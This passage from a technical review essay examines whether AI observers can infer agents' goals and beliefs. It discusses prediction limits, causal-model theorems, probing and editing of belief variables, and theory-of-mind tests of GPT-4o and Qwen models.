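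An agent's bias can even help an observer infer its preferences, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach either of two rewards only by passing a hole. A rational agent stays away whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

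### How far a rational agent's past constrains its future

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's behavior in a new environment can be impossible to predict even when the observer knows exactly what the agent wants and that it always chooses the action it expects to be best. This is because the observer still does not know everything the agent believes.

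The agent's beliefs are represented as a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes. The agent is "grounded" if its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment. The observer sees the circumstances, decisions and outcomes in that environment and has to work out which decisions the agent might make after someone changes it.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for five equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds have blood pressure at a level labeled Z = 1. Treatment 0 works for one of these two kinds, and treatment 1 works for both. Each treatment also works for one of the three other kinds. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to Z = 1. The AI has never seen how the three other kinds of patient respond at that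 level, so it could believe either of two models:

| Situation | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model chooses treatment 1 and an AI with the second chooses treatment 0, even though nothing in their past behavior could distinguish them.

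The observer can still limit what the AI might believe. Among the 40% of patients who already had Z = 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half, which is 20% of all patients. For the remaining 60%, the AI might expect either treatment to work for all of them or for none. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 must therefore lie between

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4  and  (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8.

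This range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. More generally, if the outcome Y is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out a decision d* only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, z) − P_d*(Y = 1, z) > 1 − P_d*(z).

The left side is the advantage of d over d* in cases where the new condition z already held, and the right side is the share of cases where it did not. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.6. If 90% of patients had already had Z = 1, any advantage above 0.1 would have been enough.

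Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions for the familiar environment can be off by up to 0.1, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the observed measure for at least 90% of healthy patients, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret this, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

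If an agent's past does not determine what it will do in a new environment, an observer can predict the wrong action in a test without having overlooked anything in the recordings. If it predicts the right action, it must have relied on further assumptions about agents, such as what they usually believe.

### When success under many changes requires a causal model

Testing an agent under many changes to its environment, instead of watching it in one environment, gives a positive result. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has low regret under every change in a large set, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. Regret is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy. When the regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it, and when the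 regret is zero, the model is exact.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose that left is better than right by a after one change to the environment, and right is better than left by b after another. If the first change happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise, the best decision switches when qa = (1 − q)b. If an agent switches at q = 0.25, we can infer that a is three times b. From the switching points for many pairs of changes, we can work out which variables affect which others, and how strongly.

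An observer also makes decisions, namely predictions, and its regret is the accuracy it loses compared with the best possible predictor. Richens and Everitt include prediction tasks among their examples, but they don't apply the theorem to observers of minds, so this step is an inference. Suppose that what agents have seen affects what they believe, and that their beliefs and goals together determine their actions. If the theorem applies, an observer that predicts well after every change to these variables must have learned approximately how they are connected. For this to follow, several assumptions must hold:

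- **Real causes.** Goals and beliefs must actually cause the agents' actions, and the description must include any common causes of the variables.
- **No influence.** The observer's predictions must not affect the outcome, as they would if it were an assistant. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the theorem to some sequences of decisions that do affect the outcome.
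- **All changes.** The tests must cover changes to every variable, separately and in random mixtures. Researchers would have to change what agents want, what they can see and what they believe, for example by telling them about a swap they missed.
- **Known changes.** The theorem concerns observers that are told what has changed. It also covers observers that do equally well without being told, which is harder.
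- **Consequences.** The changes must affect which prediction is best, and the scoring rule must be known. The theorem says nothing about variables that have no influence on the score, such as an agent's belief about an object it will never approach.
- **No coincidences.** The theorem holds for almost all environments, but in rare cases effects are so finely balanced that a change never alters the best decision.

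The published tests of observers fall far short of this. They change one or two things, such as an object's location or a maze's layout, and usually let the agents' beliefs follow from what the agents see. Richens and Everitt expect that success under fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, though less than a complete model. A simulation could come much closer to meeting the assumptions, because its designers can set goals and beliefs directly.

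Even if an observer met all of them, the theorem would only guarantee that the observer's predictions contain the same information as a causal model. A table listing the best prediction after every possible change would contain this information too. So the theorem does not show that the observer has separate variables for goals and beliefs, which mental-state attribution requires.

Researchers can only ever test a sample of changes, so a theorem about average performance would be more useful in practice. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several, including some for agents that choose at random to some extent and cannot see everything. The proofs treat each decision as a bet between two outcomes. If the better bet wins with probability 0.5 + m, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w has a relative regret of

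w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

When the better bet wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 5% can therefore pick the worse bet at most about 7% of the time. If two histories call for opposite bets, the agent must remember enough to tell them apart.

Applying this to the two rooms is again an inference, but it implies that an observer must remember whether each pear-seeker saw the swap to bet well on where it goes, though not necessarily as a fact about the agent's belief. Nayebi also stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. In general, even knowing exactly what each action would lead to isn't enough to determine what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. An observer might therefore know how often agents with a certain belief go to room 1 without knowing what this particular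 agent would have done with a different belief.

### Two observers with different accounts of the same agent

Suppose one observer thinks the agent in the kitchen wants tea and believes the cupboard contains some, while another thinks the agent wants to be at the cupboard. As long as the agent goes to the cupboard every morning without knowing what is inside, both observers predict its behavior perfectly. Testing them on more such mornings would not distinguish the observers, and neither would moving the furniture, since both would predict a detour.

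Researchers could tell the two observers apart by showing the agent that the cupboard is empty before it sets off. The first observer would predict that the agent stays away, and the second that it goes anyway. To choose such an intervention, researchers must first work out where the two accounts disagree. The two models of the medical AI, for example, differ only once someone fixes the patients' blood pressure.

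Some pairs of accounts can't be distinguished by any intervention on the kitchen. A third observer might hold that the agent hates tea but plans so perversely that it always ends up with some. This observer would make the same predictions as the first however the kitchen was changed, so choosing between their accounts requires an assumption about how agents plan.

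## Can we check that goal and belief variables inside a model do the work?

Besides changing the kitchen an observer watches, researchers can look inside the observer for variables that represent the agent's goal and beliefs. They can then change those variables to test whether the observer's predictions depend on them.

### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers usually look for a variable with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can detect whether an agent missed the swap, that property is decodable, but the network may not use it. In the two-room example, the observer's input shows where the agent stood during the swap, so a probe could succeed just because the network passes its input along. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, adds that a probe may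 pick up something that only correlates with the property.

Two experiments show that a readable variable can mean little, because probes can find one even when training gave the network no reason to track it. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, used probes on a network that predicts two interacting automata, simple machines with hidden internal states. In one version of the experiment, before the network was trained at all, the probes explained at least 83% of the variation in what an ideal observer would infer about those states. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked with partners that worked at different speeds. Probes could read new partners' speeds best from agents that had trained with many partners, but they also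 had some success with agents that had trained with only one and so had never needed to tell partners apart.

A stronger test is to edit the variable and check whether the prediction changes as it should. If researchers change "missed the swap" to "saw the swap", the prediction should move from room 2 to room 1 for a pear-seeker, and from room 1 to room 2 for an apple-seeker. A variable that passes has the effect of a belief, because the same edit has opposite results depending on the goal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a network's activity. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the network needed it.

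A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) copied a language model's activity from a maze with a different goal or starting position into the original run. Copying one layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers always did. The single-layer edits may have failed because the other layers preserved the original information. Copying all layers is close to just giving the model the other maze as input.

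Probes and edits can also locate the important information in different places. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. Probes easily read the count from the parts of the last layer that represent the objects, but editing those parts had no effect. Editing the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there.

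### An observer with labeled beliefs and desires

Doering and colleagues build goal and belief variables into their model, so they don't have to search for them. They train it on data from 15 simulated pedestrians with fixed preferences. The simulation has 24 places, four in each of six categories. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed.

For each prediction, the observer receives ten of the pedestrian's past walks, five recent walks and the current walk so far. Two parts of the network, called heads, turn the earlier walks into explicit estimates:

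- **The desire head** outputs π̂, which divides a probability of 1 among the 24 places according to how much the pedestrian favors each.
- **The belief head** outputs b̂, which gives for each place the probability that the pedestrian believes it to be open. It compares usual with recent behavior. Someone who normally eats at one place but has not been there lately may believe that it is closed.

A third head predicts the destination:

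goal probabilities = G(π̂, b̂, z),

where z summarizes the current walk and G is a small neural network. This design is a bottleneck, because anything the observer learns from earlier walks has to pass through the 48 numbers in π̂ and b̂. Researchers can change any of these numbers and run G again.

During training, the simulator supplies the correct destination, preferences and beliefs for every walk, so the observer might predict better just because it has received more information than other networks. To check this, Doering and colleagues trained a matched control with the same inputs, labels and heads, except that its goal head reads the network's internal summaries of the earlier walks directly. Two other networks receive no labels for mental states. One has the same inputs, and the other sees only the current walk.

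### New agents, but not harder ones

The table gives the percentage of destinations that each observer identified correctly after seeing the whole walk. "Unseen beliefs" are two patterns of closed places that never occurred in training.

| Observer | Familiar agents | New agents | Familiar agents, unseen beliefs | New agents, unseen beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 55.6 | 56.9 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
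| Matched control | 47.9 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| Same inputs, no mental-state labels | 45.8 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| Current walk only | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Count of past visits | 12.3 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 14.2 |

The bottleneck observer did slightly better on new agents than on familiar ones, but so did much simpler methods. The accuracy of counting past visits rose from 12.3% to 15.4%. An inverse planner that knew how pedestrians choose their routes improved from 34.8% to 40.4% when it saw only the first half of each walk. The new agents were evidently somewhat easier to predict, so the observer's 56.9% doesn't show that it overcame any difficulty. When the observer saw only the first half of each walk, its accuracy was 36.3% on familiar agents and 36.1% on new ones, so it did not improve as the planner did.

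The figures in the table also aren't forecasts, because the observer saw complete walks, which end at the destination. It still named the wrong place over 40% of the time, while the inverse planner was right in 93% of cases with familiar agents. Doering and colleagues explain that their network averages over all the steps of a walk, which reduces the influence of the last one.

The comparison with the matched control is more favorable to the bottleneck observer. The control's accuracy fell by five percentage points on the new agents, even though they were easier to predict. Summarizing the earlier walks as explicit preferences and beliefs may have kept the bottleneck observer from relying on details of the 15 training agents. However, this advantage was not stable. In further runs with five random seeds, the control scored 25.3% on familiar agents and the bottleneck observer scored 19.6%.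 Doering and colleagues therefore do not claim that the bottleneck always predicts best.

The two unseen belief patterns were only partly new. One combined five places that pedestrians in training had believed closed, but never all at once. The other included two places that no pedestrian in training had believed closed. Only the second pattern requires the observer to handle unfamiliar beliefs, but Doering and colleagues report a single accuracy for both.

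With new agents, the bottleneck observer beat the control by 11 points for unseen beliefs and 14 points for familiar ones, so its advantage did not come specifically from handling new beliefs.

### How much the belief variable contributes

Doering and colleagues also retrained the observer without the belief head and the recent walks. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full observer's, on both familiar and new agents, and was slightly higher at several stages of the walk. Removing the desire head lowered accuracy far more. The observer's success with new agents therefore hardly depends on its representation of their beliefs.

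False beliefs seldom matter in this simulator. Pedestrians draw a category before they pick a place, so a false belief about a café makes no difference on a walk to class. If pedestrians drew all six categories equally often, they would draw one with a closed place in about 21% of training walks. For the unseen belief patterns, the figure would be 33%, so the belief head could help on more walks. But Doering and colleagues report this ablation only for the belief patterns used in training, so we don't know whether the 55.9% on new agents with unseen beliefs depends on the belief head.

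The belief head is also inaccurate. On the validation data, it judged 76% of places correctly, fewer than the 86% it would have got by calling every place open. This is partly because training penalized it more for missing a closed place than for wrongly marking an open one. A better measure is the F1 score for closed places:

F1 = 2 × (closed places correctly marked) / (places marked closed + places actually believed closed).

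The belief head had an F1 score of 33%. If a pedestrian believes that three places are closed, a head that marks three places as closed and gets one right has an F1 of 2/6. Doering and colleagues point out that calling every place open would score zero. Calling every place closed is a more demanding comparison, and would score 24%. The head detects some false beliefs, but it also makes many errors, either missing false beliefs or marking ones the pedestrian doesn't hold.

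The head's F1 on the test data was 39%. It rose to 52% in a second version of the simulator with many more false beliefs, and Doering and colleagues conclude that a lack of examples had limited the head's performance. However, guessing that every place is closed also scores higher when closed places are more common, and would reach 46% in the second version. The head's lead over this guess fell from 15 points to less than 7, so its higher score doesn't show that it had become better at identifying false beliefs.

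Doering and colleagues reply that the belief head is there to let researchers ask what a pedestrian would do if it believed a certain place was closed, not to improve accuracy. This is a good reason to include the variable, provided the answers are right.

### Editing desires and beliefs

To edit desires, Doering and colleagues stopped each walk halfway and replaced π̂ with a profile typical of another category, leaving the beliefs and the walk unchanged. A profile averaged from the observer's estimates for that category raised the predicted probability of the new category by about 15 percentage points for familiar agents and 13.5 for new ones. An artificial profile that favored only the four places in the category raised it by about 34 and 33 points. With either profile, the effect was statistically significant for at least 27 of the 30 pairs of categories.

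Belief edits had much smaller effects. Doering and colleagues selected walks to one of a pedestrian's three favorite places, marked the destination as closed in b̂ and marked the other three places in its category as open. The destination's predicted probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never go to a place they believe is closed.

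However, the observer had received evidence against the edited belief, because the pedestrian was already halfway to the place that the belief marked as closed. For familiar agents, the edit had a larger effect earlier in the walk. But this conflict doesn't explain where the lost probability went. A pedestrian that wants food and believes one food place is closed will choose another. The three other food places together gained only about 0.6 points, so most of the lost probability went to other categories.

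Belief edits usually lower the probability of the destination but do not consistently raise the probabilities of the alternatives, which is why Doering and colleagues say that the edits work "in a complex way". When each agent counts once rather than once per walk, the result remains clear for new agents (p = 0.0006) but becomes uncertain for familiar ones (p = 0.052).

Another check suggests that the observer makes little use of what a particular pedestrian believes, although its goal head does respond to the belief numbers in b̂. Doering and colleagues altered all of those numbers at once and measured how much the observer's predictions changed. Marking every place as open had a small effect, and substituting the beliefs from other walks had about a twelfth of that effect.

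The most demanding test compares the edited observer with the simulator. Doering and colleagues gave a simulated pedestrian the same new desire or belief and let it choose a destination again. They then checked whether the edited observer predicted this choice:

| Edit | Simulator | Exact match, familiar / new agents | Among top five, familiar / new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Few false beliefs | 9.0% / 9.5% | 33.4% / 36.0% |
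| Belief | Few false beliefs | 8.9% / 8.2% | 37.2% / 35.1% |
| Desire | Many false beliefs | 18.1% / 21.5% | 43.3% / 47.2% |
| Belief | Many false beliefs | 6.4% / 7.7% | 34.7% / 36.8% |

Picking places at random would match exactly in 4% of cases and include the right place among five picks in 21%. The observer did better, and its top five also beat the researchers' baseline, which shuffled the simulator's choices. But a category contains only four places, so an observer that fully followed a desire edit would always have the right one in its top five.

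This test also exposed a weakness in the belief edits. It used 2,400 cases for each group of agents in the simulator with few false beliefs, instead of about 200 selected walks. In these cases, marking the original destination as closed very slightly raised its predicted probability instead of lowering it. Doering and colleagues describe their results as evidence of consistency under controlled conditions, and do not claim that the observer can predict in general what people would do if they wanted or believed something else.

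### What the designers decided in advance

Because π̂ and b̂ are inputs to the goal head, editing them had to change its predictions unless the head had learned to ignore them completely. Only the size and direction of the change are therefore evidence that the variables function as a desire and a belief. By that standard, the desire variable does much of what it should, but the belief variable does little.

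The observer's designers divided mental states into goals and beliefs and supplied the correct values for both, so the observer did not discover for itself that behavior depends on them. The designers also fixed the list of places that agents could want to reach or believe were closed, and each agent had one destination and unchanging beliefs during a walk. Such an observer could not represent a desire for something outside the list, or a pedestrian who changes their mind after finding a door locked.

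Other researchers have used labels with human data. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, used recordings from an earlier study of 75 missions in which people searched for injured victims in a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. Fixed rules tracked what each player had seen, and a neural network predicted which victim or room the player would go to next. During training, the researchers aligned each of ten directions in one of the network's layers with a labeled concept. Four concepts described how much time had passed and three described what was in view. The other three recorded what players had been told, such as whether they knew that two beeps meant a critically injured victim was nearby.

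The labeled layer raised accuracy from 73.0% to 84.0%. Without the three concepts for players' knowledge, accuracy fell to 69.2%, below that of the network with no labeled layer. Information about what people knew seems to have mattered for prediction here, unlike in the pedestrian simulator. But the test used only a fifth of the recordings, and Oguntola and colleagues changed the training labels instead of editing what the trained network represented about a player. They left such edits to future work.

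*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) edited beliefs in a model of how people decide what to do in a disaster. Reversing a confident belief often changed the predicted action, while reversing an uncertain one made little difference. The paper concludes that confident beliefs strongly influence actions. However, reversing a confident belief moved its value by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas reversing an uncertain one moved it by 0.5 to 0.6. Edits of equal size would give a fairer comparison.

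*MindZero* (2026) removes the need for labels by rewarding a model for suggesting mental states that would make a person's observed actions likely. Since very different combinations of goals and beliefs can make the same actions likely, the reward alone can't ensure that the suggestions are true.

### Editing observers that received no labels

Edits to separate goal and belief variables would be much stronger evidence if an observer had developed those variables just by learning to predict behavior. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) come close to this for goals in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to predict agents that visited colored squares in a set order. The training data did not label which square an agent was heading for, but probes could read it from the networks' activity, with growing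 confidence as the agent moved.

The researchers then froze each network and learned a small edit for each subgoal. In a grid world, a subgoal was a pair of colored squares. The edit added a linear transformation of the activity e at one layer:

e ← e + Uₖe,

where Uₖ is the edit for subgoal k. With Uₖ switched on, the network's predicted moves led to subgoal k. By switching on one edit after another, the researchers could make the network carry out longer sequences than any in its training data. In the grid world, agents in training visited three pairs of colors, while the test required six. None of the five transitions between pairs in the test had occurred in training, yet the edited network completed the sequence in a large share of trials.

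This recombines goals by changing something inside the network. The edits worked best in the middle layers, although probes could read the subgoals up to the last layer, so again the best layers to edit were not the ones where the subgoals were easiest to read.

The result doesn't quite show that the network already had a goal variable. The researchers used subgoal labels to train each edit until it produced the right behavior, so the edit may have supplied part of the goal. A later version learned its edits without such labels, and those edits switched when agents moved on to a new subgoal. This suggests that the division into subgoals came from the network or the data rather than the researchers. But agents in the grid world could see the whole grid, so the experiment provides no evidence about false beliefs.

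Ehrlich and colleagues edited an observer's estimates of two agents separately. The agents were the automata mentioned above, each of which receives the other's output as input. The observer saw only the symbols they exchanged and learned to predict the next ones. After training, probes could read its estimate of each automaton's hidden state almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced its estimate for one automaton with an estimate from another sequence, and compared the new prediction with that of an ideal observer given the same replacement. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the ideal observer. Weaker edits produced intermediate predictions, as expected.

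To do this, Ehrlich and colleagues worked out how the network's activity changes when the estimate changes, and wrote the new estimate in the directions they found. These were almost at right angles to the directions from which the probes had read the old estimate. The probes' directions were unsuitable because they sometimes tracked the estimate but had little influence on the prediction. The new method still failed for some automata. One edit left the prediction farther from its target than no edit, and the researchers do not know why.

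They call the estimates "beliefs", but these are the observer's beliefs about the automata, not the automata's beliefs about the world. Neither hidden state divides into a goal and a belief held by the automaton. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any two linked streams of symbols can be described as the behavior of two interacting agents, so an observer that tracks two hidden states separately may be tracking two things without minds.

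The beliefs of characters in stories are closer to what is missing here, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used causal tests to trace how language models track them. But a variable can influence predictions about beliefs without being specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that language models pass false-belief tests partly with a general mechanism for detecting divergence. An old photograph of the two rooms would also diverge from reality after the swap, without being a belief. To show that a variable represents an agent's belief, researchers should therefore check that editing it doesn't change answers about the photograph.

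## Do language models infer unfamiliar minds or draw on familiar ones?

Rabinowitz and colleagues chose every agent that ToMnet trained on, so they knew exactly how the test agents differed from the training agents. Nobody can do this for a language model, which learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text and so trains on every character, patient, defendant and chess player the text describes. An agent that follows the right-hand wall of a maze is a new kind of planner to a network trained only on agents that take short routes, but a language model's training text probably includes a guide to solving mazes that explains the right-hand rule.

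The standard tests are familiar too. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* points out that false-belief stories are common in training text, so a model could answer by recalling the stories or their usual plot. The paper cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories with varied entrances, exits, messages and moves, and searched for difficult ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult stories fell to 9%. This doesn't prove that the model had memorized the usual plot, because the search favored stories that models get wrong, and adults also sometimes fail altered versions of the task.

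Testers who cannot show that an agent is new to a model can still check whether the model treats two situations alike when they differ only in surface details.

### One theory in two worlds

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behavior. They propose three tests for such a causal model, covering coherence, abstraction and consistency. A coherent model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An abstract model applies equally well to different situations. Consistency means that the same model predicts actions from mental states and infers mental states from actions.

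In the first of the researchers' two worlds, a character stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character can't see inside but has a belief about what each container holds, and likes apples, oranges or both. With nine possible contents, nine possible beliefs and three possible sets of desires, there are 243 combinations. For each one, they described the whole situation to GPT-4o and recorded the probability it gave to the character choosing each container.

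GPT-4o's predictions agreed most closely with a rule-based model of human reasoning that uses beliefs, desires and costs, and less closely with simpler versions that left out some of the three. This supports coherence, but the task is easy. The character should cross the room to the basket only if it believes that the box holds nothing it likes and that the basket holds something it does. Only 4 of the 27 pairings of belief and desire meet this condition, so always answering "box" would be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o did predict some of the walks to the basket.

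The second world is a film festival. The character can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each film is action, romance or both. Genres replace fruits and waiting replaces walking, so every combination in one world has a counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o used one abstract theory, its answers in the first world should predict its answers in the second:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Questions in each world | Correlation between worlds |
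|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 243 | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from desires and the action | 54 | 0.78 |
| Desires, from beliefs and the action | 162 | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires, from the action | 18 | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind, although its inferences about beliefs may come close to one. The high correlation for beliefs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every question also stated what the containers really held or what the films really were. An observer that ignored the character's mind and always reported these facts as the character's beliefs would still show a perfect correlation between the two worlds.

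The low correlation for desires may understate the language models' ability to infer them. In most cases, opening the nearby box fits any desire. Under the human-like model, the action reveals the character's desires in only 36 of the 162 questions. In another 45, the character crosses the room although none of the three possible sets of desires would give it a reason to. When the action is uninformative, an observer has to rely on what people usually like, which may reasonably differ between fruits and films.

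The two worlds also aren't quite equivalent. A character that likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but one that likes only action can't watch an action romance without the romance, so it might well wait for a pure action film. Someone with a single coherent theory could therefore give different answers in the two worlds. The researchers compared GPT-4o with rules instead of people's answers, so we don't know how high the correlations would be for people.

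Muchovej and colleagues then tested in two ways whether GPT-4o's action predictions were consistent with its inferences about mental states. For the stricter check, they used Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does, to work out mental states from GPT-4o's action predictions, and compared these with the mental states it inferred when asked directly. For the more lenient one, they gave GPT-4o its own inferences as facts and checked whether it then predicted the action they were supposed to explain. It fell short of the ceiling on both checks in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but falling short of the ceiling does not support so strong a claim. Even the lenient check may have been impossible to pass completely, because in the 45 questions where no desire explains the walk, GPT-4o could succeed only by predicting actions badly.

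The researchers tested only GPT-4o, querying the May 2024 version in November 2024. They expected other language models to perform similarly but left open whether later ones would. There is some evidence that newer models are more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that for the most capable models, a single hidden state is enough to reconstruct answers and decisions across 16 different prompts. The reconstructions scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this result concerns the models' own beliefs about the world, and a model could be consistent about those without being consistent about what other people believe.

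### Training on some tests and trying others

Researchers can't control the text a language model first learned from, but they can train it further on some theory-of-mind tasks and test it on others. Sarangi and Salam (2025) did this with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They rewarded it for correct answers on different combinations of three datasets (Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM) and held out a fourth, OpenToM.

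Accuracy rose sharply on the training datasets, for example from 27% to 91.5% on FANToM. But on OpenToM, the seven trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, while the original model scored 59% when it reasoned step by step. The version trained on FANToM's two-choice questions about false beliefs was also no better than the original at listing which characters knew a fact, even though those questions were about the same kind of conversation.

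Hi-ToM asks about beliefs nested up to four deep, and here the results were odd. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Hi-ToM questions | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First- to third-order questions | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Fourth-order questions only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

After training on the first three orders, the model did best on the fourth, which should be the hardest and which it had never practiced. Sarangi and Salam suspected that it had learned some regularity in how the stories were generated. A year later, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified one in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. For 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, the answer is where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the scene. A model that follows this rule can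 answer nearly all of these questions without nesting one belief inside another.

Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest shortcuts and tested whether these worked, and they also looked for telltale wording. They flagged four datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on. The 2025 result may therefore reflect the training data more than what small models can learn.

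To find out, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen models of the same size on the datasets that had passed the audit. They trained one group with reinforcement learning, in which the models wrote out their reasoning and received a reward if the final answer was correct. They used supervised training to teach another group to give the correct answers directly.

| Test, accuracy in percent | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement with reasoning |
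|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order questions, after training on first-order ones | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Household questions moved to five new settings, such as outer space | 47.8 | 69.0 | 80.9 |
| ToMATO, a set of conversations, after training on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| ExploreToM, after training on OpenToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

They also made small changes to OpenToM stories that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 83% to 66% for the supervised model. The first model had evidently learned to rely more on what the characters wanted.

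Transfer to other datasets was modest, though. Accuracy on ToMATO rose by only about three percentage points, and the larger gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because that dataset contains shortcuts. The audit also flagged a suggested rule only if it beat the baseline by at least 20 points, so weaker shortcuts may remain in the other datasets. Neither study held out a combination of goal and belief. Even if one had, the same combination might well appear in the model's earlier training text.

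### Beliefs, photographs and copied variables

Another approach is to look at how a model reaches its answers. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* compares three tasks, mainly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the second, a photographer photographs the truck before it moves. The third is a few lines of Python that copy a list and then change the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copy are out of date. Each task also has a version in which they are up to date, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the code gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

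The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They took a head's output from one version of a prompt, inserted it into another version, and measured how far the answer shifted. Heads in the middle layers signal whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. When both this difference and the answer changed, the sum of the two groups' separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined effect.

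Much the same middle-layer heads were responsible in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects for photographs and at 0.90 with those for code. The signal also transferred between tasks when the researchers measured how divergence changed the output of 22 of these heads in each task, then added that change to the heads' output in the belief stories. The change taken from photographs shifted the model toward the other answer by 23.2 units on its internal scale, slightly more than the 20.9 units for the change taken from belief stories. The change taken from code shifted it by 15.6 units. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. In the code task, the change taken from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the change taken from code.

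These heads therefore don't represent beliefs in particular. This undermines one common argument, that a correct false-belief answer is evidence of a theory of mind, because anyone who makes it must explain why a correct answer about an old photograph isn't also evidence. People may do the two tasks differently, because in brain-imaging studies the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs.

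A model can use a general mechanism and still attribute goals and beliefs to an agent, because it may build its variables for them from parts it also uses elsewhere. People likewise attribute knowledge to a friend when they use ordinary memory to keep track of what the friend knows.

More importantly, divergence is only part of what a model needs to know about a belief. If Alice and Bob have different outdated beliefs about the truck, a signal that both beliefs are outdated doesn't distinguish them. Alice also has goals, unlike a photograph. To predict where she will go, a model has to combine her goal with where she thinks the truck is, but the question in these stories always supplies the goal by asking where she would go to find the truck. The paper acknowledges that it did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs, and that the models may also have circuits specific to beliefs.

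### Systems that propose a mind and check it

Some systems use a language model to suggest what an unfamiliar agent might want and believe, and then test the suggestions against what the agent did. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use this idea to automate inverse planning. Researchers normally write the list of possible goals and beliefs by hand for each task, whereas AutoToM asks a language model to do it:

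1. The model picks out the observable events and the fewest mental variables that might answer the question.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, such as "believes the roses are fresh".
3. It estimates how probable each value makes the other values and the observed events, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates.
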